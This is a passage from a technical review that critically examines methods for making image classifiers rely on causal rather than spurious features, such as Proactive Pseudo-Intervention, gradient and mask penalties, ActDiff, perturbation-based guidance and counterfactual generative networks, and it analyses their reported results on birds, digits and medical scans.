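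The gain on CUB is hard to interpret. The test birds come from the same collection as the training birds, so habitat helps in the test too, and accuracy could have risen because the network made better use of either anatomy or habitat. It could also have risen because the network trained on a greater variety of pictures, as the correctly labelled pictures with borrowed holes may help by themselves. The 2020 preprint has no run with the positive contrast alone and none with random masks, so we can't tell how much of the gain comes from deleting the evidence and reversing the label.

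The lung experiment uses LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of CT scans in which four radiologists marked lesions. The researchers cut out square patches centred on spots that at least one radiologist had marked, and labelled a patch positive if at least three had. The network therefore predicts whether the radiologists agreed that the spot was a lesion. Because the spot is always in the middle, a mask taken from another patch would usually cover it, so the researchers shifted these masks at random.

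Ordinary training of Inception_v3, a standard image network, gave an AUC of 0.921, and PPI with the box mask gave 0.941. This means the share of pairs of one positive and one negative image that the network ranks in the wrong order fell from 7.9% to 5.9%. Wang and colleagues also compare PPI with three other networks, which scored between 0.823 and 0.874. Ordinary Inception_v3 already beats all three, so most of PPI's lead over them is not due to PPI.

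The 0.941 is also the best result among the masks tested, and the preprint does not mention separate data for choosing the mask. It gives no error bars, only a remark that a few repetitions gave consistent results. Readers cannot easily estimate the sampling error themselves, because the reported size of the lung collection, 1,085 images, is probably a mistake. The preprint gives the same number for the retinal scans, where it matches the sum of the four sites.

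### The pooled retinal scans

The retinal task is to recognise geographic atrophy, in which patches of the retina waste away. Each scan is a three-dimensional volume of 100 slices. Inception_v3 gives each slice a probability of atrophy, a small extra layer assigns the slice a weight, and the weighted sum is the volume's score. The data are 1,085 volumes from 275 people. Wang and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation, testing on each fifth of the data after training on the other four fifths. The mean AUC rose from 0.877 to 0.925, and its standard deviation across the five tests fell from 0.040 to 0.023. The box mask gave a mean AUC of 0.937.

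Yang also reports that the model trained with PPI and WBP differs significantly from the others by the DeLong test, a standard way to compare two AUCs, but he gives no p-value. The usual form of this test assumes that all cases are independent. Here each person contributed about four volumes on average, and four scans of one person carry less information than scans of four people, so the usual test would overstate the significance.

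Repeated scans cause a worse problem if the same person appears in both the training and test data. A network could then recognise an eye from training and reproduce its label. The preprint's appendix describes the data, the sites and the network, but not whether the researchers kept each person's scans in one fold. If they did not, both AUCs are too high, and the difference between them may partly reflect how well each network memorised individual people.

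The site is another non-causal feature that can raise the score in this test. About 22% of the volumes from site B show atrophy, compared with 32% at site A, 34% at site D and 50% at site C. A network that recognised only the site, and scored every scan by that site's rate of atrophy, would reach an AUC of 0.63 on the pooled data, where chance is 0.5. The pneumonia classifier used its metal token in the same way. Because the pooled data come from all four sites, a higher AUC on them does not show whether PPI made the network less dependent on the site.

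### Training at one site and testing at another

To remove that advantage, Wang and colleagues trained on scans from one site and tested on scans from the others. The table below shows the AUC with ordinary training before the arrow and with PPI after it. The diagonal shows results on held-out scans from the training site.

| Trained at | Tested at A | Tested at B | Tested at C | Tested at D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
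| A | 1.000 → 1.000 | 0.854 → 0.906 | 0.832 → 0.877 | 0.827 → 0.865 |
| B | 0.810 → 0.851 | 0.874 → 0.975 | 0.850 → 0.863 | 0.906 → 0.910 |
| C | 0.860 → 0.954 | 0.779 → 0.875 | 0.873 → 0.904 | 0.862 → 0.931 |
| D | 0.748 → 0.824 | 0.792 → 0.846 | 0.836 → 0.853 | 0.961 → 0.904 |

With PPI, all twelve cross-site AUCs rise, and their mean goes from 0.830 to 0.880. The mean of the four same-site AUCs rises less, from 0.927 to 0.946, so the gap between the two means narrows by about a third. The cross-site gains are the best evidence for PPI, because a feature peculiar to the training site doesn't help at other sites. Repeated scans of the same person also can't inflate the cross-site AUCs, provided nobody attended two sites.

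The twelve rises are weaker evidence than they seem, however, because the three cross-site results in each row presumably come from the same trained network. If PPI had no effect, and each row were as likely to fall as to rise, all four rows would rise one time in 16. The results also have no error bars. If the researchers tested on every scan from the other site, the usual formula gives a cross-site AUC a standard error of roughly 0.03, and somewhat more after allowing for repeated scans of the same people. The change for training at B and testing at D, from 0.906 to 0.910, is therefore negligible. The largest change, from 0.779 to 0.875 for training at C and testing at B, is hard to dismiss, even if some of it comes from variation between training runs.

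The gains also vary by training site. Networks trained at site C improved by 0.086 on average when tested at other sites, while those trained at site B improved by 0.019. Site C has the most positive scans, 131 out of 260, and site B has 73 out of 334, but four sites are too few to tell whether this explains the difference.

With ordinary training, the network trained at site D scored 0.961 on its own site but averaged only 0.792 on the others, the worst average of the four. With PPI, its own score fell to 0.904 and its average elsewhere rose to 0.841. Yang repeats the preprint's explanation that site D has a strong spurious correlation, which helps at D and hurts elsewhere, and that PPI partly removes it. The drop at D fits this explanation, because we would expect the score there to rise too if PPI had simply produced a better network. With PPI, the networks trained at the other three sites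 also average 0.902 on D's scans, so the network trained at D has practically no advantage there.

But the explanation rests on a single drop of 0.057 at the smallest site. Site D has 176 volumes, of which 59 show atrophy, and the preprint does not give the size of the test set. If a fifth of the volumes were held out, the test set had about 35, 12 of them positive. An AUC of 0.904 would then have a standard error of about 0.06, so the drop could easily be noise.

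The researchers also don't identify the correlated feature. One candidate is the padding described in their appendix. Some scans at site D came from a different type of machine and were smaller, so the researchers padded them by repeating the left and right edges. A network could learn to recognise the padding, but this would help only if the rate of atrophy differed between people scanned on that machine and everyone else. The appendix doesn't give those rates.

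On the diagonal, where each network is tested at its own site, the network trained at A scores 1.000 with either kind of training. This could be because scans of the same people were in both the training and test sets, or because the test set was small and easy. With PPI, the network trained at C does better at A and D than at C. Scans from some sites are evidently easier to classify than others, so the gap between familiar and unfamiliar sites is only a rough measure of how well a network transfers.

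All four sites (the National Eye Institute and the Duke, Emory and Devers eye centres) belong to one study, which recruited people from a larger study called AREDS2. They gathered scans for a common purpose, so they probably differ less from one another than ordinary hospitals do.

### What the saliency maps add

Wang and colleagues also use saliency maps as evidence that their method finds causal features. On the CUB test pictures, they deleted the points that each map scored highest and measured how much the network's prediction score fell. A larger fall means that the map found points that matter more to the network. The falls were as follows:

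| Saliency map | 100 points deleted | 1,000 points | 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.035 | 0.269 | 0.554 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.074 | 0.238 | 0.524 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.031 | 0.283 | 0.616 |
| WBP | 0.263 | 0.576 | 0.662 |

WBP leads by a wide margin, especially for small deletions. Deleting even 100 points, less than a thousandth of the picture, caused a drop of 0.263. But all the maps describe the same VGG11 network, trained in the ordinary way, so the table only compares mapping methods and is not evidence about training with PPI. Yang later presents the CUB test as a result for PPI and uses ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, to test WBP on a network trained without PPI. WBP, alone or combined with PPI, does best in both tests.

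The deletion test also suits WBP particularly well. Deleting a pixel changes it by its own value, so the score changes by roughly the gradient times the input, which is what WBP computes in a ReLU network. A plain gradient map can assign high importance to a pixel that is already close to zero, where deleting it changes little. Some of the drop in score may also come from the holes themselves, since a network trained in the usual way has never seen images with holes. The preprint mentions no retraining on the damaged images, which would have shown how much usable information the deletions left.

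Wang and colleagues conclude from the table that WBP "specifically targets the causal features". But the test finds the pixels that change the network's prediction, which need not be the ones that determine the correct label. If a network classified animals by habitat, the test would find pixels from the habitat, such as the rocks.

The example pictures make the results harder to interpret. The case for PPI begins with an ordinarily trained network whose relevance propagation map highlights rocks and bulrushes. But in the preprint's own comparison of maps, WBP applied to an ordinarily trained network highlights the birds. If WBP is right, that network was already relying largely on the birds, and PPI had little to correct. If relevance propagation is right, WBP misses the background, and a WBP map that shows only the bird doesn't prove that a network ignores the rocks. The opening illustration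 can't settle this because it compares an ordinary network mapped by relevance propagation with a PPI network mapped by WBP, so both the training and the mapping method differ.

The evidence on the medical scans comes from visual inspection. Ophthalmologists judged that maps from PPI networks focused on the retinal layers likely to contain abnormalities, while maps from ordinary networks sometimes highlighted the corners of the image. These ophthalmologists were co-authors, and the preprint describes no blinding or scoring scheme. For the lung scans, the researchers show maps beside radiologists' outlines and call them mostly consistent, but don't measure the overlap. They also treat PPI's more concentrated maps as an advantage, but the L1 penalty on the map trains the network to produce such maps, and a map could become more concentrated without highlighting a more relevant area.

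### What the experiments leave out

The experiments did not test PPI on birds shown against different backgrounds, which would be the natural test for a method whose leading example is birds on rocks. Waterbirds had provided a version of this test since 2019, and using it would only have required training on the usual mix and reporting worst-group accuracy. Accuracy on waterbirds on land would be much higher if PPI removes the habitat feature, but unchanged or lower if PPI mostly strengthens the feature a network already relies on. Average accuracy on CUB is compatible with either outcome.

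The experiments also do not compare Proactive Pseudo-Intervention with other methods against non-causal features. In the tests across the four sites, the only baseline is ordinary training, and on the lung scans the baselines are network designs with no special protection against non-causal features. The abstract by Wang and colleagues nevertheless claims superior performance "relative to competing solutions, especially on out-of-domain predictions". The procedure of Sagawa and colleagues, which minimises the error of the worst group, would have been an obvious comparison on the pooled retinal scans, because the researchers knew the site of every scan. As far as the published record shows, no hospital outside the study has tried the trained networks on its patients.

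### Publication, wording and code

*Proactive Pseudo-Intervention: Causally Informed Contrastive Learning For Interpretable Vision Models* appeared as a preprint in 2020. By 2023 the method was a chapter in Yang's dissertation, where the title had "Pre-informed" in place of "Causally Informed". Wang and colleagues kept the new title when they published the work in February 2025 in the proceedings of the First AAAI Bridge Program on AI for Medicine and Healthcare.

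The abstract changed in the same direction. Besides renaming the saliency module, the researchers rewrote the last sentence. The 2020 abstract called the maps "causally trained" and compared them with "their non-causal counterparts". The 2025 abstract says only that the maps of models trained with PPI are more succinct and meaningful. Both abstracts claim that PPI guards against features "with no causal relevance" and achieves superior performance. Yang's chapter also leaves out the formula for P(Y|do(x)), though it still describes PPI as "causally-informed" and says that it targets causal features. The new wording fits the method better, since neither the losses nor the experiments establish that the features PPI keeps are causal. The tables of main results for the four sites are identical in the preprint and the dissertation.

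No independent group appears to have published a replication. The preprint's link to the source code contains the placeholder "author_name" in place of an account name, and the dissertation chapter omits the link. According to both texts, the retinal data will be made public. Other researchers could reimplement the method from its formulas and test it on CUB, CIFAR-10 and the lung scans, which are all public. To repeat the tests across the four sites, which provide the strongest evidence for the method, they would also need the retinal scans and a record of which scans belong to the same person.

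## Training with masks drawn by experts

PPI computes its masks from the network's own saliency maps, so they cannot show whether the bird or its habitat matters. A person can supply that information by outlining the bird. Several training methods use such outlines to make a network ignore the rest of the picture. These methods need the outlines only during training, and the trained network classifies pictures without them.

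A mask M represents the outline, with M_d = 1 if pixel d lies in the relevant region and M_d = 0 otherwise.

### Penalising gradients outside the mask

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a penalty to the classification loss:

$$L = L_{cls} + \lambda \sum_d (1-M_d)\left(\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\sum_k \log p_k\right)^2$$

Here p_k is the probability the network gives to class k, and the derivative measures how strongly a small change in pixel d affects the log probabilities. The factor 1 − M_d drops every pixel inside the outline, so the penalty applies only to sensitivity to the background. Ross and colleagues chose not to reward large gradients inside the outline, because a good classifier can have small gradients there when a picture lies far from the decision boundary.

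They first tried the method (RRR for short) on images of 5 × 5 pixels, in which either of two rules gave the correct label. In one class, the four corners had the same colour and the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. With ordinary training, the network always learned the corner rule. When the researchers marked the corners as irrelevant, it learned the top-row rule instead. They had to mark about 5% of the images, or only 50 images if every training batch included marked ones.

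The second test used handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training set but was random in the test set. An ordinary network got 55% of the test digits right, compared with 96% for the same network on digits without squares. Penalizing the network for relying on the squares returned accuracy to the level for clean digits.

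The strength λ is hard to choose. Researchers normally pick such settings by accuracy on held-out validation data, but if the squares also predict the digits there, accuracy is highest with no penalty. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty and the classification loss are roughly equal, which in their experiments meant λ = 1,000. For cases without annotations, they also used the gradients of each trained network to set the mask for the next, and had a person choose among the resulting networks.

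Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, adapted the idea to medical images, where the outline marks a lesion. For two classes with scores y₀ and y₁, their main version is

$$L = L_{cls} + \lambda \left\| (1-M)\odot\frac{\partial |y_1-y_0|}{\partial x} \right\|_2$$

It uses the difference between the scores because a pixel that raises both equally has no effect on the decision. The two penalties are closely related. Let z = y₁ − y₀, and let p be the probability of class 1. Then

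$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_d}\big[\log p + \log(1-p)\big] = (1-2p)\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial x_d}$$

For two classes, RRR therefore penalises the same gradient as GradMask, but its squared penalty has an extra weight of (1 − 2p)². This weight is 0.96 at p = 0.99, 0.04 at p = 0.6, and zero at p = 0.5. Because of this weight, which GradMask doesn't have, a network can lower the RRR penalty by becoming less confident, even if it relies on the background as much as before.

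In the toy model used for PPI, the score is z = a × bird + r × rocks, starting from a = 1 and r = 2, and PPI made the network rely even more on the rocks. If a person outlines the bird, however, GradMask adds a penalty of λ|r|. With λ = 0.5, the penalty lowers r at a rate of 0.5, while the classification loss raises it at a rate of only 0.047. So r falls to zero, and a keeps growing because raising it still lowers the classification loss. The result doesn't depend on which weight was larger at the start.

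The first results on real scans were modest. Simpson and colleagues trained on only 64 or 128 images per task and averaged the test AUC over 20 runs. With GradMask, the average rose from 0.809 to 0.836 for livers, from 0.776 to 0.783 for pancreatic tumours and from 0.864 to 0.877 for hearts, but fell from 0.826 to 0.798 for brain tumours. If the runs are independent, the fall for brain tumours is almost four standard errors and the rise for livers almost three, while the other two changes could be noise. These experiments tested whether GradMask reduces overfitting on small samples, and none of them included a known non-causal feature.

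### Comparing an image with a shuffled copy

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency Is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, a study revised in 2021, introduced a third method, ActDiff. It makes a copy of each training image in which the region inside the outline stays intact and the pixels outside it change places at random:

$$x_{masked} = M\odot x + (1-M)\odot \mathrm{shuffle}(x)$$

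The loss then penalises the distance between the network's representations o of the two versions:

$$L = L_{cls} + \lambda\,\| o(x_{masked}) - o(x) \|_2$$

Shuffling destroys the shapes in the background but keeps its brightness values, and because the order is new each time, it leaves no constant trace like the dark holes in PPI's masked images. The copy is a pseudo-intervention that keeps its correct label, as long as the outline contains everything that determines the label. In contrastive learning terms, the original and the copy form a positive pair. There are no negative pairs, but the classification loss prevents the network from giving every image the same representation.

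ActDiff can also catch things that a gradient penalty misses, because shuffling changes the background a great deal.

The study compared these methods with two others that use the same outlines. Masked training trains the classifier on the shuffled copies and tests it on plain images. The adversarial method trains a second network to tell the representations of plain and shuffled images apart, and trains the classifier to prevent this.

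### Crosses, hearts and pneumonia

The first data set was synthetic. Each picture contains one or two crosses, which can appear anywhere, and the label is the number of crosses. A small box also appears in a bottom corner. In the 500 training pictures, it is on the right when there are two crosses and on the left when there is one. In the validation and test pictures, the sides are reversed. With ordinary training, the network scored an AUC of 0 because it had learned to use only the box's position.

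The network learned to count the crosses with ActDiff, masked training and the adversarial method, although the adversarial method took longer. GradMask and RRR stopped the network from relying on the box, but training with them was unstable and the network never reached the best score. Across the training runs, networks with better saliency maps also had higher AUCs. Masked training was an exception, because its maps still highlighted the box even though the network classified correctly.

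Viviano and colleagues then built two tasks from real chest X-rays. In the first, the network had to recognise an enlarged heart in images from two collections, PadChest and one from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). In the training set, 90% of the patients with enlarged hearts came from PadChest, while in the validation and test sets 90% came from the NIH. The mask for this task was a plain circle that excluded the edges of the image, because earlier networks had picked up hospital-specific cues around the shoulders.

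The second task is to recognise pneumonia, with boxes around the affected areas as masks. The non-causal feature is the camera view, which is whether the X-rays passed through the chest from front to back or back to front. Again, 90% of the positive cases in the training set had one view, and 90% of those in the test set had the other. For comparison, the researchers also built a version of each task without the link between the non-causal feature and the label.

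The overlap score measures the quality of a saliency map. It compares the expert's mask with an equal number of the map's highest-scoring pixels, dividing the area the two regions share by the total area they cover. The table gives means over ten training runs, and its overlap scores are for gradient maps.

| Training | Heart, linked: AUC | Heart, linked: overlap | Heart, no link: AUC | Pneumonia, linked: AUC | Pneumonia, linked: overlap | Pneumonia, no link: AUC |
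|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.76 |
| Masked | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.75 |

A network that recognised only the hospital would score an AUC of 0.10 on the reversed test set. It would rank the diseased patient higher in 1% of the pairs and give both patients the same score in another 18%, with each tie counting as half. The ordinary network's 0.70 on hearts therefore shows that it had learned a good deal about hearts, while its 0.20 on pneumonia suggests that it relied mostly on the camera view.

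On hearts, the masks helped only a little. Masked training had the highest AUC, but it recovered less than a third of the 0.23 lost to the link, and its results varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.09). The gains for masked training and GradMask are slightly more than two standard errors, and ActDiff's is less than two. Differences in saliency-map overlap do not explain the ranking by AUC. ActDiff and GradMask increased the overlap a great deal, while masked training slightly reduced it compared with ordinary training.

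On pneumonia, a higher AUC did not mean greater overlap. ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, while its overlap fell from 0.10 to 0.08. Overlap also fell for the other two kinds of map the researchers computed, although in one sentence they call the change a minor increase. GradMask had the best overlap, 0.17, but its AUC was 0.49, no better than guessing.

When there was no link to remove, ActDiff also did worse than ordinary training, scoring 0.63 against 0.93 on hearts and 0.60 against 0.76 on pneumonia. GradMask scored almost as well as ordinary training. A hospital that doesn't know whether its data contain such a link therefore risks lower scores by using ActDiff.

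### How far to trust these numbers

Viviano and colleagues chose the settings and the best epoch by the AUC on validation images with the same reversed link as the test images. Someone with data from only one hospital can't do this. They used the same procedure for ordinary training, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but the scores are probably higher than a user could expect.

The results for RRR are weak evidence about the method. The search covered values of λ from 0.0001 to 10 and selected 0.0001, the lowest, in both linked X-ray tasks. Such a weak penalty may have had almost no effect, which would explain why RRR matched ordinary training on pneumonia (0.21 and 0.20), but not its poor result on hearts (0.57).

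ActDiff's success on pneumonia is also puzzling. The researchers suspected that too strong a penalty had reduced its performance on the unlinked tasks, so they repeated the search with much smaller values of λ allowed. On the linked pneumonia task, the search selected a λ of about 10⁻¹², and the AUC was 0.71, slightly higher than before. They suggest that even a tiny λ has a strong effect because the masks are small. But with that λ, the distance between the two representations would have to be about a trillion for the penalty to match a classification loss of 1, so something other than the penalty seems to have produced the gain.

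One possible explanation is the learning rate, the size of the training steps, which was almost 600 times smaller than for ordinary training. With such small steps, the network may have learned less about the camera view. It may even have become biased towards the view that goes with pneumonia in the reversed data, since the researchers selected for high scores on such data. That bias would also explain why ActDiff scored higher with the link (0.68) than without it (0.60), which should not happen if the network does not use the view. However, the search for ordinary training could have selected a similarly low rate, and it selected a high one. Another possible explanation is that the shuffled copies pass through the network during training and can affect its normalisation layers, whatever the value of λ. Running ActDiff with λ set to exactly zero, and ordinary training at the same learning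 rate, would help to separate these explanations.

The overlap figures are also hard to interpret because the study doesn't subtract a chance level. If a mask covers a fraction f of the image, a map that highlights the same number of pixels at random has an expected overlap of about f/(2 − f). For a circle that covers half the image, this is 0.33, not far below the 0.40 from ordinary training. For pneumonia boxes that cover a tenth of the image, it would be 0.05. Where overlap fell from 0.10 to 0.08, both maps were poor.

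### Non-causal features that an outline cannot exclude

Viviano and colleagues conclude that the root cause of poor generalisation "may not always be spatially defined". A non-causal feature can lie inside the mask. For example, changing the camera view alters the lungs as well as the shoulders and torso, so a network that uses only the lungs can still detect the view. A feature such as the overall contrast of a scanner's images has no location, so no mask can exclude it. The rocks behind a bird are easier to exclude because a person can draw a line between them and the bird.

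The researchers also explain why a map can highlight the background even when the network generalises well. A filter that a convolutional network learned from features inside the mask can also respond to similar features outside it. This probably happened with masked training on the crosses. The box never appeared in a useful form during training, so the network could not have learned to use it as a clue, but the filters for crosses may still have responded to its edges.

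They acknowledge that their samples were small, that the shifts between training and test data were large, and that all the real images were medical. They call for tests in other settings before anyone concludes that saliency and generalisation are unrelated, and add that methods that control saliency without masks might show a stronger relation.

### Later evidence on saliency and generalisation

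The largest recent test had a similar result, although it used ordinarily trained networks. For *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on NIH X-rays and tested them on X-rays from other NIH patients, from Stanford and from Hanoi. For each positive finding, they measured how strongly the saliency map concentrated on the chest. They then calculated how often a correct finding had a more concentrated map than a wrong one, a measure that works like an AUC.

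For the convolutional network, the maps scored 0.484 at the NIH and 0.487 at Stanford, no better than chance. In Hanoi they scored 0.618, but the network's own confidence scored 0.685. Adding the maps to a confidence-based error detector improved it by at most 0.011 at any site. In Hanoi, adding them made the convolutional network's detector worse, because the researchers had calibrated it at the NIH, where concentrated maps were slightly more common with wrong findings after accounting for confidence. The association was reversed in Hanoi, and the researchers attribute much of the reversal to the different mix of findings at each hospital.

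Chapagai and colleagues also explain why a wrong finding can come with a plausible map. A confident false alarm results from strong evidence for the disease, and that evidence usually lies in the chest, as it does for a correct finding. Their test counts the whole chest as the right region, so it could not detect a network that relied on the wrong part of a lung. The test also concerns errors on individual patients, whereas Viviano and colleagues compared whole networks. Both studies found that a map in the right place is poor evidence of a correct decision.

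The overlap score itself may be part of the problem. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) points out that overlap compares a map with a person's drawing, neither of which involves the model. It examined two networks that estimate from ultrasound how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. Their overlaps were similar, at 3.55 and 4.20 times the level of random maps, but deleting image regions and measuring the effect on the output clearly distinguished them.

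*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) adds that if a network has learned a shortcut and the map correctly shows it, users may call the map bad because they expected a different one. Low overlap can therefore mean either that the network uses the background or that the map describes the network badly. Viviano and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by using three kinds of map, including one made by covering parts of the image and measuring the change in the scores.

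### The case for guiding networks with explanations

Researchers who favour such training mostly accept that the early penalties were weak and propose better ones. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) argue in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that a gradient penalty makes the network's output insensitive to the background only at the training images, so the output can still change with the background between them. In their two-dimensional example, the boundary between the classes is insensitive to the irrelevant feature at every training point but bends between those points. Strongly smoothing the whole network removes the bend but also weakens the response to relevant features.

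Their alternative changes the pixels outside the outline and requires the network to keep the right answer:

$$L = L_{cls}(x) + \alpha \max_{\|\epsilon\|_\infty \le \kappa} L_{cls}\big(x + (1-M)\odot\epsilon\big)$$

Because of the maximum, training looks for the change ε, of at most κ per pixel, that raises the loss most. Random changes take less computation but can fail when the background is large. Heo and colleagues show this failure in a linear model with D background pixels that each give the answer exactly, and one relevant feature that gives it with noise of variance 1/K. After training with random changes, the relevant feature has weight K/(K + D). For K = 10, this weight falls from 0.5 with 10 background pixels to 0.01 with 990.

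The table shows worst-group accuracy in per cent for three of their data sets: digits beside a patch of colour that reveals the label in training, plant leaves photographed in a laboratory, and skin lesions, with a coloured patch beside half of the harmless ones.

| Training | Digits | Leaves | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.5 | 54.8 | 55.9 |
| Gradient penalty (RRR) | 46.2 | 68.2 | 60.2 |
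| Worst-case changes | 51.4 | 78.5 | 64.4 |
| Both | 95.8 | 76.7 | 67.5 |

These gains are larger than those Viviano and colleagues found on hearts, and in each case the non-causal feature lies outside the outline. The leaf test replaces the background with a uniform colour, so it directly favours any method that ignores the background.

On skin lesions, combining both methods raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 55.9% to 69.6%, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 79.6% to 70.4%. The mean of the two rose by only about 2 points, so most of the change could come from the network classifying fewer lesions as cancerous. With the gradient penalty alone, accuracy on cancers fell to 63.2%, and the mean was lower than with ordinary training.

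Another objection to masks is that they are expensive. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, replaced exact outlines with boxes and found that guidance could work with boxes on as few as 1% of the training images. Their loss falls as the share of positive saliency inside the box rises, and it doesn't require the network to use everything in the box. They report better generalisation on a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird in the training set has water behind it and every landbird has land. On ordinary photographs, they also count a higher share of saliency inside the box as a success, but this is not evidence of better generalisation, because their loss trains the network to produce it.

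It is also uncertain how much of the benefit comes from the expert's knowledge. *From Attribution to Action* (2025) compared several masks for guiding a network's saliency maps and found that guidance improved performance. Masks that a second network learned during training worked best, but even a mask that copied each pixel's brightness helped, though it contained no expert judgement about what is relevant. Ross and colleagues had already noted that penalising the gradient at every pixel can improve generalisation by itself. A comparison with randomly placed masks of the same size would show how much the expert's outline adds.

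## Training on generated images that separate object from background

Methods based on outlines leave the habitat in the picture and train the network to ignore it. A generator, a network that produces images, can replace the habitat instead. This adds pictures the training set lacks, such as species A among reeds, and the original label still applies to each new picture as long as the generator changed only the habitat.

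An ordinary image generator learns to imitate the combinations of features it was trained on, so if all the zeros in the training set are red, it cannot produce a green one. In *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, Sauer and Geiger (2021) trained a variational autoencoder, a standard type of generator, on handwritten digits in which each digit had its own colour. They hoped that one of its adjustable inputs would control colour and the other shape, but each input changed both. They therefore built the separation of such features into the design of their own generator, the Counterfactual Generative Network (CGN).

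### Three generators and a composer

A CGN has one network for the object's shape, one for its texture and one for the background. Each takes a class label and some random numbers. The shape network produces a mask m, with values near 1 on the object and near 0 elsewhere. The texture network produces a picture f filled with the object's surface, and the background network produces a scene b without the object. A fixed formula, the composer, combines them:

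$$x = m \odot f + (1-m) \odot b$$

Where the mask is 1, the pixel comes from the texture, and where it is 0, the pixel comes from the background.

During training, all three networks receive the same label and the same random numbers. For photographs, the composed picture has to match the one that BigGAN, an existing generator for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, makes from the same inputs. After training, each network receives its own randomly drawn label, which allows a billion combinations. One published example has the shape of a German shepherd and the texture of a king penguin, on the background of a bittern (a marsh bird).

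Matching BigGAN's pictures would not separate the three factors, because the texture network could draw the entire picture and the mask could be 1 everywhere. Sauer and Geiger prevent this with a loss for each network:

- The shape loss pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1 and penalises masks that cover less than 10% or more than 90% of the picture. (The printed formula penalises any departure from 10%. This is presumably a misprint, since the trained masks cover about 30% on average.)
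- For the texture loss, the program cuts 36 small patches from where the mask is highest, arranges them in a 6 × 6 grid and enlarges it to full size. The texture network has to produce something similar to this grid, which contains the object's surface but not its outline.
- The background loss uses U2-Net, a pretrained network that marks the most conspicuous object in a picture. Training reduces what U2-Net detects in the background, so the object shrinks and finally disappears.

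On ImageNet, much of the separation comes from pretrained parts. All three networks start as copies of BigGAN, and U2-Net extracts the mask from the shape network's output. U2-Net learned to find objects from 10,553 photographs in which people had marked the objects. The method therefore needs no new outlines, but it relies indirectly on those used to train U2-Net. For handwritten digits, Sauer and Geiger used no pretrained parts. The texture network cuts its output into patches and shuffles them, and a second texture network draws the background.

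Switching off the losses one at a time shows that the model can generate good images without separating object from background. Without the texture loss, the images scored 198.4 on the Inception score, an automatic measure of quality and variety. This was close to BigGAN's 202.9 and well above the 130.2 achieved with all the losses. But the average mask value rose to 0.9, which means the texture network was drawing nearly the whole image.

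### Results on digits and photographs

Sauer and Geiger tested the method on three versions of the MNIST digits. In the training images, the label goes with the digit's colour in the first version, the colours of the digit and background in the second, and the digit's striped texture and the background's veined texture in the third. In the test images, only the shape goes with the label. They trained a classifier on real and counterfactual images to predict the label given to the shape network, so in the counterfactual images colours and textures carried no information about that label. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. Guessing would get 10%.

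| Training | Coloured digit | Coloured digit and background | Textured digit and background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.9 | 10.3 | 10.1 |
| With images from an ordinary generator | 40.7 | 10.8 | 10.4 |
| Learning Not to Learn | 81.8 | 69.9 | 11.5 |
| Invariant risk minimisation, 2 environments | 59.8 | 67.7 | 11.3 |
| Invariant risk minimisation, 5 environments | – | 78.9 | 76.8 |
| With counterfactual images | 95.1 | 89.0 | 85.7 |

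The ordinary generator adds pictures with the usual combinations of features and helps very little, so the gain comes from the new combinations. Of the other two methods, Learning Not to Learn is given the information that colour is irrelevant, while invariant risk minimisation is given only the environment each picture comes from and looks for features that predict the label equally well in all environments. With counterfactual images, the researchers specified that shape was the relevant feature by choosing the shape label as the target.

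They also tried the method without that choice. They trained a separate classifier to predict each factor's label and compared the three in environments where colour matched the label 90%, 95% or 100% of the time. Only the shape classifier was stable, with an accuracy of about 85.1% in each environment. Accuracy rose from 82.5% to 90.2% for the background classifier and from 58.7% to 65.1% for the object-colour classifier. Background colour was the best predictor in the fully correlated environment. The generator could separate the factors, but identifying the causal one required data from several environments.

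For ImageNet, the classifier has a shared network with three heads, or final output layers. On counterfactual images, one head is trained to predict the shape label, one the texture label and one the background label. On real images, training compares the average of the three outputs with the true label. Each training batch contains 256 real and 256 counterfactual images.

The researchers tested the heads on pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. When an ordinary network recognised either the shape or the texture, it chose the shape 21.4% of the time. The shape head chose it 54.8% of the time, the texture head 16.7% and the background head 22.9%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 76.1% for the ordinary network to 74.0% for the average of all three heads. The 54.8% is for the shape head alone, so it and the 74.0% do not describe the same classifier.

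Another test places cut-out objects on backgrounds taken from images of either the same class or a random class. The drop in accuracy from same-class to random-class backgrounds measures how much the classifier depends on the background.

| Training | Original pictures | Background from same class | Random background | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6 | 86.2 | 78.9 | 7.3 |
| With counterfactual images | 94.2 | 83.4 | 80.1 | 3.3 |

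The drop in accuracy from matching to random backgrounds shrinks by 4 points, but 2.8 of these come from lower accuracy on matching backgrounds and only 1.2 from higher accuracy on random ones. If these figures come from the average of the heads, part of the remaining drop is due to the head that learned to classify by background.

### Two replications

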